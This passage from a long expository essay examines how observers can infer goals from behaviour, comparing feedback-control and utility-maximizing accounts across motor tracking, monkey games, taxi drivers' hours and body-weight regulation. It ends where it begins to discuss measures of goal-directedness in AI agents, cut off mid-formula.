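A later experiment shows that a good fit may barely constrain an individual parameter. In *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control*, Parker, Weightman and colleagues (2020) used recordings from 28 people. They fixed the delay at each of 60 values, from about 2 to 480 milliseconds, and refitted the other parameters each time. For unpredictable targets, the fitting error stayed almost constant for delays up to about 250 milliseconds.

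The example above suggests why. While the target rises steadily, the error stays at 20 pixels, so a controller that reacts to the error from a tenth of a second ago moves at the same speed as one that reacts to the current error. The delay matters only when the error changes quickly, and these targets moved slowly. An observer could measure the delay better by making the target jump and timing the pause before the person responds.

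The delay did matter when the target moved up and down in a regular sine wave. People trailed such targets by only 54 milliseconds on average, compared with 221 for unpredictable ones. The ordinary controller fitted best with a delay of under 2 milliseconds, which is impossible because visual corrections to hand movements take at least about 100 milliseconds. Parker and colleagues therefore tried a second controller, which shifts the target's position forward in proportion to the target's speed and keeps the cursor on that extrapolated point. It fitted the sine-wave data significantly better than the ordinary controller for delays above 170 milliseconds, but it had no advantage for unpredictable targets at any plausible delay.

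The reference value may have stayed the same in both tasks while the controlled variable changed. The same may happen when people chase balls and toy helicopters. An observer who fitted only the ordinary controller to the sine-wave recordings would have got a decent fit, but would have inferred the wrong controlled variable and an implausibly fast nervous system.

### A price for effort

The maximizer's account of tracking begins with a cost function. Inverse optimal control is the counterpart of inverse reinforcement learning for continuous movement, and it works backward from the movement to the costs that would make it optimal. Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, assume that a person who follows a target tries to minimize the total over time of

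(distance from cursor to target)² + c × (size of movement)²

where c is the price of effort. The person can't see exactly where the target is, so she acts on a running estimate of its position. Straub and Rothkopf compare four models, each of which contains the previous one as a special case:

- The **ideal observer** estimates the target's position through noisy vision. This model ignores movement and treats the estimate as if it were the response.
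- The **optimal actor** also has to move the cursor. Its movements vary, and it is unsure of the cursor's position too, but effort costs it nothing.
- The **bounded actor** pays a price for effort.
- The **subjective actor** pays for effort and may also have mistaken beliefs about how the target moves.

Since the models are nested, nobody has to decide beforehand whether effort matters. If a person were indifferent to effort, the fitted c would be near zero.

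Straub and Rothkopf reanalysed recordings of three people who had used a mouse to track blurred blobs of varying faintness. The same people had also judged the position of these blobs in a standard forced-choice vision test. The test measured their visual uncertainty independently, a check that most attempts to infer hidden quantities lack. On average across the five clearer kinds of blob, the ideal-observer model put people's visual uncertainty at 3.46 times the value from the vision test, and the subjective actor model put it at 2.39 times. For the faintest blobs, the ratios were 5.87 and 4.40.

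Accounting for effort and clumsiness therefore brought the estimates closer to the vision test, though not very close. Straub and Rothkopf point out that standard vision tests also disagree with one another. They suggest that people may sometimes have given up following the faintest blobs while they could still see them. If so, the weight they gave to effort varied, whereas the models assume it is constant.

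The models were compared using a score that estimates how well each would predict new data and allows for the greater flexibility of the larger ones. The subjective actor scored best for all three people, with more than 98 percent of the total weight. It also reproduced the timing between the target's movements and the cursor's better than the ideal observer did (a correlation of 0.86 with the real pattern, against 0.61). In a second set of recordings, in which three people followed a target with a finger, the subjective actor scored best for two and the bounded actor for the third. The subjective actor also scored best on data from a person, two monkeys and a marmoset who followed a moving pattern with their eyes.

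The fitted beliefs are perhaps the most interesting result. In the mouse experiment, two of the three people moved as if the target had some momentum, although it took a fresh random step each time. Someone with this belief will overshoot when the target turns and then have to come back. A model without beliefs could fit the overshoot only as noise or an odd preference.

However, all four candidates come from the same family, and none is a controller with a fitted reference value. Those that move the cursor all assume that the person wants it exactly on the target. Reaction time isn't a free parameter either. If a person's real delay differs from the one the analysis assumes, the fit has to account for the difference through another parameter, making the person seem reluctant to exert effort or poor at seeing.

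### One lag, several explanations

Suppose a recording shows a cursor that stays 200 milliseconds behind a steadily moving target. In the controller model without damping, the lag is one divided by the gain, so the gain is 5 per second.

Now suppose the person is a maximizer who minimizes the squared error plus c times the squared speed of the cursor, and who thinks the target is equally likely to move in either direction next. The formula that links a linear controller's gain K to the weight c gives c = 1/K² here, because the cursor stays where it is when nobody moves it. A gain of 5 therefore corresponds to c = 0.04.

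| Lag behind the target | Gain per second | Price of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 10 | 0.01 |
| 200 ms | 5 | 0.04 |
| 400 ms | 2.5 | 0.16 |

One analyst would report that the slowest of these people has a quarter of the fastest one's gain, and another that he weights effort sixteen times as heavily as the fastest one does. Both describe the same rule for moving the cursor, so a longer recording of the same task wouldn't help them choose between the two descriptions.

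Poor vision produces a lag too. Suppose a target takes a random step of about one pixel in each frame, at 60 frames a second, and a person's readings of its position are off by about six pixels. The best estimate of its position then moves only 15 percent of the way toward each new reading. When the target moves steadily, this estimate trails it by about 90 milliseconds, even if the person has no reason to limit effort and moves their hand perfectly. An analysis that ignores effort must attribute more of the lag to vision. This helps explain why the ideal-observer model, which also attributed the variability of people's movements to vision, overestimated their visual uncertainty.

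Doubling the strength of the agent's actions distinguished a fixed rule from a cost function for the stick-balancer, but it doesn't here. The optimal gain for a cursor that stays put depends only on how heavily effort is penalized, so a maximizer with a joystick twice as sensitive would keep using it in the same way, as would a controller with a fixed gain.

Two other changes would be more useful. If the experimenter made accuracy four times as valuable, for instance by paying for it, the maximizer would double its gain and cut its lag from 200 to 100 milliseconds. If the program pushed the cursor away from the target at a speed of three times the gap per second, the maximizer would raise its gain from 5 to 8.8. A fixed controller would keep its gain at 5 in both cases. A controller that retunes itself might speed up too, but its model doesn't predict by how much.

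Straub and Rothkopf ran one test of this general kind. The five conditions of the finger-tracking experiment differed in how randomly the target moved. The researchers fitted the models to four conditions and predicted the fifth, and the subjective actor again did best. But in models of this type, the target's randomness affects only how the error is estimated, not the rule that turns the estimate into a movement. The test therefore supports the perceptual half of the model but gives little evidence about how it weighs effort.

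Neither Parker's group nor Straub's fitted both kinds of model to the same recordings, and their measures of fit aren't comparable. Comparing the models on existing data might not be decisive either. In practice, Straub and Rothkopf use a version of their model whose gains stay constant throughout a trial. As a description of movement, their bounded actor is a feedback controller that acts on a smoothed estimate of the error. If it fit better than Parker's model, the smoothing might be the reason. If it fit worse, it might only lack an offset or a delay, which would be easy to add.

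The two fits are better treated as estimates of different things. Parker's model estimates where a person holds the cursor but cannot represent how much she would give up to hold it there. Straub's model assumes the position and estimates that trade-off. Both estimates could matter to someone who wants to assist her.

### Goals that move

Experimenters can see the target in a tracking experiment, but what a person or animal is heading for in daily life is usually invisible and keeps changing. Iqbal and Pearson (2017), in *A Goal-Based Movement Model for Continuous Multi-Agent Tasks*, tried to infer such a goal from the movements of monkeys playing a video game. Iqbal, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Latent goal models for dynamic strategic interaction*, extended the analysis to 59,884 rounds.

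The game resembles a penalty shot in ice hockey. One monkey uses a joystick to move a puck from the left of the screen to a line on the right. Another slides a bar up and down to block it. The winner gets a drop of juice.

The model gives each player a desired position on the screen, g, at every instant. A controller compares g with the player's actual position and moves the joystick to reduce the difference, using the error's size, how it has built up and how fast it is changing. The desired position also moves. A neural network takes both players' positions and velocities and produces a blend of up to 20 regions towards which g may shift next, and a penalty on large jumps keeps its path fairly smooth. This is close to Powers's picture of layered control, in which a higher system sets the reference value for a lower one, except that the higher system here is a statistical summary of what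 the monkey tends to do.

Iqbal and Pearson present the method as a form of inverse reinforcement learning and call the function that attracts the goals a value function. The 2019 paper explains that this function is closer to a policy, because it doesn't add up future rewards. The function describes where the shooter is likely to aim next, given where everyone is, but it doesn't include juice or describe why the shooter aims there.

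Iqbal and colleagues acknowledge a serious problem with letting the reference value move at every instant. Whatever the player does, and whatever the controller's settings, some path of goals would produce exactly that movement. Suppose the screen runs from −1 to 1 and a monkey holds the joystick a quarter of the way up. His goal is about 0.25 above the puck if the proportional gain is 1, but about 1 above it if the gain is 0.25. A joystick at full tilt gives even less information, because any goal far enough away would explain it. When the researchers fitted the model without special precautions, the goals ran far off the screen.

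To deal with this, the researchers started the fit with a simple proportional controller and penalized goals well outside the playing area. These are sensible assumptions about monkeys, but the inferred goals depend partly on them. The recordings constrain the goal's direction more than its distance.

Without such limits, the moving reference would be the controller's equivalent of a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever happened. The model has to be justified by its predictions. From about half a second into a round, the shooter's inferred goal predicted where the puck would end up better than the puck's velocity did. It also predicted this better than the shooter's gaze until the last 0.3 seconds, when the monkey was presumably looking at where the outcome would be decided. The positions and velocities of both players together predicted the ending better than the inferred goal alone,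 but adding the goal to them improved the prediction.

The model can also generate rounds of play. These looked much like real ones, whereas two simpler versions produced poorer or less varied play. In the 2017 study, the goal-based model reproduced all the main kinds of path, while two standard neural-network generators produced only a few. These comparisons rest largely on how the paths look when plotted. Iqbal and colleagues also reset the goalie's goal in the middle of a simulated round. The simulated shooter went up when they set the goal at the bottom of the screen and down when they set it at the top. This confirms that the goals affect play in the model, but the test was not run on monkeys.

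Some facts about the game needed no goals at all. In sessions where shooters changed direction more often, they won more, by nearly five percentage points for each additional change. (Whether goalies gained too is unclear, because the paper's abstract and its results disagree.)

Iqbal and colleagues doubt that the model could predict rounds in which the puck starts upward if it were trained only on the other rounds. An observer who knew that the shooter wanted to get past the bar could make at least a rough prediction for an unfamiliar opening. The model therefore identifies the monkey's momentary destinations but not the lasting goal that generates them.

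The same laboratory has also used the other approach. Pearson Lab's *New papers on strategic decision making* (2019) announces the monkey study and a second study, which describes each participant's play in a competitive game with a policy and a value function. Both depend on the state of the game and the identity of the opponent. The results may apply fairly widely, since people and monkeys played a similar penalty game in much the same way in *Neuronal mechanisms of dynamic strategic competition*.

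### Errors that people leave alone

According to an old theory of movement, the brain first plans a path for the hand and then tracks it. The brain would then be a feedback controller whose reference value changes on a fixed schedule. Todorov and Jordan (2002), in *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination*, argue instead that the brain uses whatever feedback rule best achieves the task with the least effort. Such a rule corrects an error only if the error interferes with the task.

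In one simulated task, two hands start 20 centimetres apart and have to meet, but it doesn't matter where. Suppose both drift one centimetre to the right of their usual paths. A controller that tracks the planned paths will pull both of them back. The optimal rule does nothing, because the hands will still meet. If the left hand instead drifts one centimetre left and the right hand one centimetre right, they are two centimetres further apart than planned, and both rules correct the error.

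Correcting a harmless error wastes effort and adds noise, because a larger command to the muscles produces a more variable movement. In a companion paper, *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, Todorov and Jordan derive, for a broad class of systems, the rule that such errors should be left alone. Let v(x) be the cost that an optimal agent still expects to incur from state x. The best action pushes in whatever direction lowers v, and more strongly where v is steeper. If a deviation leaves the agent at a point where v is flat, the best correction is zero.

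They also prove that adding a planned path to the agent's goals generally makes it worse at the original task, because it then spends effort correcting errors that didn't matter.

The main evidence comes from people who moved a hand through 5 targets in one condition and 21 targets along much the same path in another. If people track a planned path, the number of targets shouldn't affect where along the path the hand's position varies most. But with 5 targets, the hand's position varied more between targets and less at them than it did with 21. People were evidently steering for the targets and not closely controlling the path between them.

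People also moved faster with 5 targets, which makes any movement noisier. To check whether this could explain the difference, Todorov and Jordan built path-tracking controllers that reproduced the average path and speed in each condition. These predicted greater variation all along the faster path, whereas people's variation rose between targets.

An older experiment pointed the same way. Eight people either moved through six targets or traced smooth curves. The difference between the largest and smallest variance along the path was 2.10 times the average variance with targets and 1.43 times with curves. The two conditions didn't use matching paths, so the test is less direct.

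The theory accounts for the pattern of variation but not its overall amount. Todorov and Jordan adjusted the noise in their simulations to match how much people's movements varied. They also set the penalty on effort manually, making it large enough to have some influence but not so large that the simulated hand fell short.

A defender of feedback control can reasonably reply that people were controlling a different variable. A controller that senses the gap between the two hands and has a reference value of zero closes any gap but ignores drift that both hands share, just as the optimal rule does. In the experiment with targets, the controlled variable could be the distance by which the hand is going to miss the next target. Todorov and Jordan's optimal agent is itself a feedback controller that acts on an estimate of its state. So the evidence counts heavily against the idea that people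 control a planned path, but not against feedback control in general.

The maximizer is still useful here because it derives the strength of each correction from the task. Todorov and Jordan doubled the weight on errors at a target half as wide as the rest, and the simulated hand became more consistent there. An analyst with a controller model would also expect a higher gain near a small target, but would have to measure the gain.

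An observer who doesn't know the task could use the principle to infer the goal without disturbing anything. She can watch many repetitions and look for combinations of movements that vary little while their parts vary a lot. If the positions of two hands scatter by several centimetres but the gap between them never exceeds a few millimetres, the hands are probably supposed to meet. In simulations of 100 randomly generated tasks, Todorov and Jordan found that the agent's state tended to vary less in the directions where errors cost more. But something may also vary little because nothing disturbs it or because a mechanical link holds it in place, so the observer would still want to push one hand and see whether the other follows. Todorov and Jordan cite earlier experiments in which people whose movements were disturbed compensated in this way, preserving the result rather than the usual movement.

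One finding fits neither account well. When a visual distortion makes straight reaches look curved but leaves the endpoint unchanged, people gradually compensate for about 25 percent of the apparent curvature. Someone who cared only about the endpoint would seem to have no reason to compensate, while someone who controlled the straightness of the path she saw would compensate fully. Todorov and Jordan answer that the compensation depends on how the nervous system interprets the distortion. If it partly mistakes the change in vision for a change in how the arm moves, it will partly adjust the movement.

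This may be right, but it lets the theory fit almost any figure, since nobody measured what the nervous system believed. The defender of control has similar freedom, because two controllers, one for the endpoint and one for how the path looks, could produce 25 percent with the right gains. Asking people halfway through the reach to point to where they feel their unseen hand is would at least show how much of the distortion they had attributed to the arm.

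## Field data: earnings targets, body weight and rising ambitions

In a tracking experiment, the experimenter chooses the goal, which lasts about a minute. Many goals an observer would like to recognize last for days or years, such as earning enough money, staying at a certain weight or getting better at something. Researchers have argued for decades about whether people pursue these goals as controllers or as maximizers, and much of their evidence comes from records collected for other purposes.

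### Taxi drivers with a target

A New York taxi driver typically leases a cab for a 12-hour shift, pays a fixed fee plus fuel, keeps the fares and goes home when he likes. Suppose he stops once he has made $240, so he works eight hours on a day that pays $30 an hour and six on a day that pays $40. He is a feedback controller whose controlled variable is the day's income. He might also be a satisficer. Both would stop at the same moment, because a driver can't easily get rid of surplus income. A standard utility maximizer would instead work longer on days when an hour pays well and take his time off on slow days.

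Economists measure this with an elasticity, the percentage by which hours change when hourly earnings rise by 1 percent. A strict income target implies an elasticity of −1. In *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* (1997), Camerer, Babcock and colleagues estimated it from three sets of handwritten trip sheets covering 1,826 shifts. The elasticity was significantly negative in two of the three sets and about −1 for inexperienced drivers, so Camerer and colleagues proposed that drivers work until they reach a daily target.

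This evidence is weakened by the fact that trip sheets don't record hourly earnings. The analyst divides the day's income by the hours worked, so any mistake in the hours creates a spurious negative relationship between hours and hourly earnings. If a driver earns $240 in eight hours but his sheet shows ten, he seems to have worked a longer day at $24 an hour instead of $30. To address this problem, Camerer and colleagues used the earnings of other drivers on the same day as an instrument. In the two larger samples, this made the estimates more negative, at −0.93 to −1.31, so recording errors can't be the whole explanation.

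The economist Henry Farber pointed out that the instrument doesn't remove influences that all drivers share. On an evening when many drivers want to be at home, they work fewer hours, and those still driving earn more per hour because they find passengers more easily. Hours fall as hourly earnings rise, even though no driver has a target. Earnings also vary within a day, so the day's average is a poor estimate of what a driver would have earned by continuing to work.

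*Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (Farber, 2014) repeated the analysis with electronic records of about 5 million shifts by 8,802 drivers. The plain method gave an elasticity of −0.10, but using other drivers' earnings as an instrument changed it to +0.59. A shared wish to go home would push this estimate down, so it can't explain the positive sign. The elasticity was higher for night shifts (0.63) than for day shifts (0.37), which makes sense because day drivers usually have to hand over the cab to someone else.

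Farber found 7 percent fewer cabs on the street in rainy hours, but drivers' hourly earnings were no higher than usual. Cabs had passengers for more of each hour but covered less distance with them. This counts against the popular application of the target theory that his title refers to, which holds that taxis are scarce in the rain because drivers reach their earnings targets early and go home. The drivers who went home probably did so because they disliked driving in the rain.

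### A target inside a utility function

A positive average elasticity doesn't rule out targets altogether, because a maximizer can have one too. A reference-dependent utility function measures income from a reference level and gives more weight to a dollar below it than to a dollar above it. In Farber's version, a day's utility is

(1 + α)(Y − T) − cost of effort, if Y is below T

(1 − α)(Y − T) − cost of effort, otherwise

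where Y is the day's income, T is the target and α is the size of the kink at the target. Consider a driver who expects $30 an hour and would normally work eight hours, so that T is $240. Let α be 0.2, and let the cost of effort rise with the square of the hours. The table shows how long he works when his hourly earnings turn out differently, compared with a maximizer without a target and a controller with a fixed one.

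| Hourly earnings | Maximizer, no target | Maximizer with a kink | Controller, fixed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24 | 6.4 hours | 7.7 hours | 10 hours |
| $28 | 7.5 hours | 8.6 hours | 8.6 hours |
| $32 | 8.5 hours | 7.5 hours | 7.5 hours |
| $40 | 10.7 hours | 8.5 hours | 6 hours |

Between about $27.40 and $33.50, the maximizer with a kink is indistinguishable from the controller. On a very bad day, the maximizer quits before he reaches $240, and on a very good day he keeps working past it. An observer can therefore tell the two apart by looking at days with big surprises.

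In the usual theory, due to Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, a person's target T is what they expect to earn. A driver who knows that Friday will be busy has a higher target on Friday, so only surprises can make him stop early. Farber could predict about seven-eighths of the variation in average hourly earnings from the calendar and the fare rules, which leaves little for targets to explain.

He then looked at the half of days when average earnings were closest to his prediction, all within 1.8 percent of it. A driver with a noticeable kink should have an elasticity of −1 on such days, but the estimate was +0.38. (Farber also calculates that targets should matter on about 98 percent of days, but he seems to have entered the elasticity where his formula needs its inverse. The corrected figure is nearer 90 percent, which doesn't affect the result for the closest half.) The published version,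 *Why you can't find a taxi in the rain* (2015), concludes that income targets are not an important factor in drivers' daily decisions.

However, drivers vary widely around this average. According to *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points* (Thakral and Tô, 2021), Farber's published elasticity estimates are negative for a third of day-shift drivers and a seventh of night-shift drivers. Farber also found that new drivers with low elasticities were more likely to quit, while those who stayed learned to work longer when pay was good. So a typical experienced driver is probably a maximizer in this respect, but that is weak evidence about any particular driver, especially a new one.

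### Targets that move

In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?*, Farber analyzed whether drivers stopped after each trip instead of comparing whole days. Using 584 trip sheets from 21 drivers, he found that the hours a driver had worked predicted stopping much better than the money he had made. In *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply*, Farber used the same sheets to estimate a hidden income target for each driver. Drivers may have had such targets, but the targets varied greatly from day to day, and most shifts ended before the driver reached the target.

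Crawford and Meng (2011), in *New York City Cab Drivers' Labor Supply Revisited*, reanalysed these data with two targets, one for income and one for hours. They set each target to the driver's average on earlier shifts on the same day of the week, rather than estimating it. Hours worked predicted when a driver would stop if his early earnings were better than expected, and income predicted it if they were worse. Crawford and Meng infer that drivers tend to stop at whichever target they reach second. A maximizer without targets has no reason to switch between stopping based on hours and stopping based on income.

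But in an earlier version, *New York City Cabdrivers' Labor Supply Revisited* (2008), Crawford and Meng reported the opposite pattern, in which income mattered on good days and hours on bad ones. They also presented that pattern as what a theory of targets predicts. In the later version, they attribute the reversal to how they first sorted the days, which used earnings from the whole shift, including the part they were trying to explain. The correction is sensible, but the later result gives the theory less support because the theory also fits the opposite result.

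Thakral and Tô had far more data, from about 5.8 million shifts in 2013. For a driver who had worked for 8.5 hours, earning 10 percent more that day raised the probability of stopping by about 3 percent. The increase was about 10 percent if the extra money came in the eighth hour, but little or nothing if it came in the first four hours. This doesn't fit a fixed target, since a dollar moves a driver the same distance toward the target whenever he earns it.

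Their explanation is that the target adapts. They estimate that it adjusts for about 40 percent of unexpected earnings within an hour and 90 percent within four. A driver who unexpectedly makes an extra $50 is $50 ahead of his target at first, $30 ahead after an hour and $5 ahead after four. If the target adapted instantly, he would be an ordinary maximizer, and if it never adapted, he would have the fixed target that Camerer and colleagues proposed.

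Bessone and Pugliese (2021), in *Can income targeting be explained by dynamic sample selection?*, show that drivers without any target could produce the same pattern. Suppose half of the drivers are tired and half are fresh. After a bad hour, the tired ones go home and the fresh ones all work through the next hour. After a good hour, everyone stays, and the tired ones leave an hour later, when earnings are back to normal. Half of the drivers therefore quit in the hour after a good one and none in the hour after a bad one, although nobody is adding up the day's income. In some versions of their model, recent earnings also appear to have the strongest effect.

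Bessone and Pugliese checked this with 452 data-entry workers in Chennai, whose pay per item switched between a high and a low rate for reasons unrelated to their own behaviour. The usual analysis found that earlier income strongly affected quitting, and that most of the effect came from recent income, as in New York. Bessone and Pugliese then compared only workers who had just carried on at the low rate, which showed that they still had energy left, whatever they had earned before. Among these workers, the effect of earlier income disappeared.

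This method can't measure the effect of the most recent pay, which Thakral and Tô found to be the largest. But on some days the employer paid people to stay until exactly five o'clock, so hardly anyone dropped out. On those days, higher earnings still didn't make people work less hard or take more breaks. The study shows that selection can produce the same pattern as an adapting target, but not that it did so among taxi drivers.

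Windfalls test for earnings targets more directly. *Towards an Understanding of Reference-Dependent Labour Supply* (Andersen, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a foreign customer paid randomly chosen betel-nut sellers in an Indian market 500 rupees one morning for a pack that normally cost 17. This was about a week's earnings, so any seller with a fixed daily target should have gone home. The sellers who received it stayed as long as the others and haggled just as hard. Andersen and colleagues note that a target could have adapted to the windfall by the end of the day.

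Another possibility is that such sellers control a narrower variable than the money they have. *The Daily Grind*, a study of Kenyan bicycle-taxi drivers, found that drivers became abruptly more likely to quit once they had earned what they needed that day. Yet when the researchers gave them cash at random, the drivers didn't work less to offset it. By the test for the controlled variable, they weren't controlling cash in hand, though they may still have been controlling the amount they earned.

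### Leaky tanks and body weight

Most adults' weight changes slowly even though the amount they eat varies widely from day to day. According to the set-point theory, the body is a feedback controller that adjusts appetite to keep weight or fat near a reference value. The settling-point theory has no such reference value. Speakman and colleagues (2011) compared the two in *Set points, settling points and some alternative models*.

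A leaky tank is a simple example of a settling point. Suppose water runs in at 100 litres an hour and leaks out at 2 litres an hour for every centimetre of depth. The level settles at 50 centimetres, and if someone empties a bucket of water into the tank, the level gradually returns to 50. Nothing in the tank represents that depth. If the inflow rises to 120 litres an hour, the level rises to 60 centimetres and stays there.

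A body would work like this if its appetite never changed but it burned more energy as it grew heavier. Suppose each kilogram gained burns an extra 30 kilocalories a day. Someone who starts eating 300 more kilocalories a day will then gain 10 kilograms and stop, without any controller.

Like the ball in the bowl, the tank recovers from a disturbance without controlling anything. Emptying the bucket doesn't change the inflow, whereas a controller would adjust it. *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain* reviews experiments in which researchers fed animals extra calories by tube. The animals voluntarily ate less, and after the tube feeding ended they kept undereating until their weight returned to its original level. Two rhesus monkeys ate nothing for up to 35 days. This can't be a simple settling point, because the animals' reduced appetite clearly helped bring their weight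 down.

According to *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans*, no theory of how people regulate their weight is generally accepted, and in rich countries the food environment may override whatever biological control exists. In *Nutrigenomics of Body Weight Regulation*, Keijer, Hoevenaars and colleagues (2014) prefer a settling point to a fixed reference value, partly because a fixed value is hard to reconcile with the worldwide rise in obesity.

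In a third theory, the body controls its weight only at a lower and an upper limit. Between them is a dead zone like the divided agent's, though it need not involve any conflict. *Obesity: an evolutionary context* describes Speakman's argument that evolution would favour this arrangement because extra fat protects against starvation but makes an animal easier to catch, and these effects roughly cancel over a wide range. According to *The dual hypothesis of homeostatic body weight regulation*, how the body might enforce the upper limit is completely unknown.

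Evolutionary models also connect this dispute with the first one. *Fatness and fitness* notes that models of how an animal should feed to maximize its chances of survival and reproduction often give a critical level of reserves below which it should try to gain more. An animal that feeds optimally therefore has a reference value, which can shift with the season and the food supply.

### How hard appetite pushes back

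The best estimate of the feedback in humans comes from SGLT2 inhibitors, diabetes drugs that disturb energy balance without dieting by making the kidneys release glucose into the urine. *The expanding role of SGLT2 inhibitors beyond glucose-lowering to cardiorenal protection* puts the loss at 240 to 320 kilocalories a day. If nothing else changed, patients would lose about 6.5 kilograms in six months, but they typically lose 2 or 3.

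In *How Strongly Does Appetite Counter Weight Loss?*, Polidori, Sanghvi, Seeley and Hall (2016) used the weights of 153 patients over a year to calculate how the patients' eating must have changed. They found that for every kilogram people lose, they eat about 100 kilocalories a day more. They also burn less energy, but that change is less than a third as large.

A rough calculation shows why appetite has to be part of the explanation. If a person lost 280 kilocalories a day, and their body burned 30 kilocalories a day less for each kilogram lost, they would be 4.7 kilograms lighter after six months if their appetite didn't change. If their appetite also rose by 95 kilocalories a day for each kilogram lost, they would be only 2.1 kilograms lighter, which is close to what doctors observe.

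However, Polidori and colleagues inferred food intake from weight rather than measuring it. *Central Responses to SGLT2 Inhibition*, a 2026 review, warns against treating the two as the same. It also cites a 24-week trial of a similar drug in which neither appetite hormones nor self-reported appetite changed consistently. The feedback may be real but hard to notice from day to day, or some other adaptation may explain what the model represents as appetite.

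Later work fitted the same model to treatments that act on eating. *Physiology of the Weight Loss Plateau* gives the change in daily intake as

ΔI = −P − k × ΔW

where ΔW is the change in weight, P is a constant push from the treatment and k is the gain, which is 95 kilocalories a day per kilogram without treatment. A push of 1,000 kilocalories a day would eventually take off 8 kilograms, and the patient would be halfway there in about 43 days. A better drug could double the loss in two ways. If it doubled P, the patient would still be halfway in 43 days, but if it cut k to about a third, getting halfway would take 86. The shape of the weight curve can therefore separate the push from the gain. In the fits, semaglutide, tirzepatide and gastric bypass surgery all weakened the feedback, while dieting did not.

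Weight curves are much less informative about whether the body has a reference value. In this equation, a push of 950 kilocalories a day has the same effect as lowering the reference value by 10 kilograms: the patient loses 7.6 kilograms. The same problem arose with the pushed controller earlier. Suppose a second treatment could halve the feedback gain and change nothing else. If the drug is a constant push, the loss will grow to 12.3 kilograms, because the feedback resists the push less. If the drug has lowered a reference value, the patient will regain some weight and end up with a loss of only 6.1 kilograms, because the feedback was keeping her weight down. Regaining weight would be good evidence for a reference value, and the evidence would be stronger if she then resisted both gains and losses from the new weight.

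Even strong feedback doesn't require a stored target. *Rules for body fat interventions based on an operating point mechanism* (Bar, Karin and colleagues, 2023) draws two curves, one for how much an animal eats at each level of fat and one for how much fat it ends up with at each level of eating. The animal's stable weight is where they cross. Exercise shifts the second curve, so the animal gets thinner but eats more. Resistance to leptin, a hormone that fat releases, shifts the first, so the animal gets fatter and eats more. These predictions agree well with data from rodents. An observer who knew only the crossing point might call it the animal's goal, but couldn't predict how either change would move it.

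### Goals that rise after success

A runner who meets a goal of finishing ten kilometres in 50 minutes may then aim for 48. The psychologists Albert Bandura and Edwin Locke used this pattern as an objection to control theory. A thermostat set to 20°C doesn't raise its own setting to 22°C once the room is warm enough. If people acted only to reduce error, they would stop after reaching a goal, but they often create a new error by choosing a harder one.

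Letting the reference value adapt isn't enough to answer them. The target that Thakral and Tô describe rises toward what the driver has already earned but doesn't exceed it, whereas the runner's goal is beyond anything she has done.

The standard reply uses Powers's hierarchy, in which higher controllers set the reference values of lower ones. Perhaps the runner is controlling her rate of improvement, with a reference value of two minutes a season. Repeating her 50 minutes would then leave an error at the higher level, which she corrects by lowering her goal to 48. This explanation is coherent, but, as with Lenin's status, it can be tested only if its defender names the higher variable before the goal changes.

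Suppose the organizers of her next race accidentally make the course too short, and she finishes in 46 minutes. If she is controlling her rate of improvement, she is now a season ahead and should train less for a while. If she always aims to beat her last time by two minutes, she will aim for 44 and train as hard as before. If she is controlling her rank among her friends, the short course will make no difference, since they all ran it, but she will raise her goal if a friend overtakes her. If she is a maximizer who weighs faster times against the effort of training, she would aim for a faster time when a big race offered places to anyone under 45 minutes, even if her friends' times and her rate of improvement stayed the same.

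Each of these predictions could fail, so the reply can be tested, at least for a variable that someone can disturb. Testing it with one result per season is slow, and laboratory tasks are faster. Abeler, Falk and colleagues found in *Reference Points and Effort Provision* that people work longer when the experimenter leads them to expect higher earnings, although Thakral and Tô note that later experiments on expectations have had mixed results. Such a study shows that an outsider can change a reference value, but not what changes it when people raise their own goals.

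### What records can settle

Passive records can rule out a goal that implies a definite pattern of behavior. A fixed daily earnings target implies shorter days when pay is unexpectedly high, and the taxi data were enough to reject it for most drivers. Records are much less useful for choosing between a moving target and no target. Adding millions of shifts reduces random error, but not the bias from tired drivers going home after bad hours.

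A change with a known date doesn't necessarily distinguish the two kinds of driver either. Farber cites a study of two permanent fare increases in New York, which found a labor supply elasticity of about −0.2. Drivers who kept their old income targets would work less after a fare increase, but so would ordinary maximizers, because a permanent increase makes them richer and lets them take more time off.

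A taxi company could run a better test by doubling the fare on a single trip for randomly chosen drivers, early in the shift for some and late for others. A maximizer without a target would hardly react, a driver with a fixed target would go home sooner whether the extra money came early or late, and a driver with an adapting target would go home sooner only if it came late. If the company chose the late group at random from drivers who were still working, and compared them with the others still working over the next few trips, tired drivers would be equally common in both groups. The extra money would also have to be part of the metered fare, because New York's drivers may, like Kenya's, count only money they earn toward their target.

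## Behavioural tests of trained AI agents

In most respects, a trained AI agent is easier to study than a person. An observer can copy it, restart it from the same moment and run it thousands of times. If it works in a simulation, she can also change anything around it. She may even know the reward function its developers used, but that doesn't establish the agent's goal, because policies with quite different goals can score well in training. Some researchers therefore measure how well a goal explains what an agent did, while others change the situation and watch what it does next.

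### Scoring a goal by its predictions

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two descriptions of a system that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the system follows a table that gives its next move from its last move and the kind of square in front of it. There are about 10¹⁴ such tables. Described as an agent, it heads for one of the balloons and usually takes a best step toward it. Each description gives the observed moves a probability, averaged over all the tables or all the balloons. If both descriptions are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

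P(agent | moves) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of the moves under the agent description and D is their probability under the device description.

The odds were more than 200 million to one that a system running in circles for 25 steps was a device, and about 940 to one that a system that went straight to a balloon was an agent. Another system took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36, and the odds that it was an agent were nearly 100,000 to one. These odds were higher than for the direct route because the longer path included more moves that the tables predicted badly.

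The formula can only rank the descriptions on the observer's list. It gave a system that moved at random a 92 percent probability of being a device, although neither description predicted the system well. All four goals on the list were places to reach, so none would have fitted a controller that stayed two squares from the nearest wall, and the formula would probably have classed it as a device. Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case because its rule (heat when the room is colder than the setting) and its goal (keep the room near the setting) are about equally simple to state.

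MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the two-way choice with a score. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better one can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a utility function U than by guessing at random. For a single decision with n possible actions, it is

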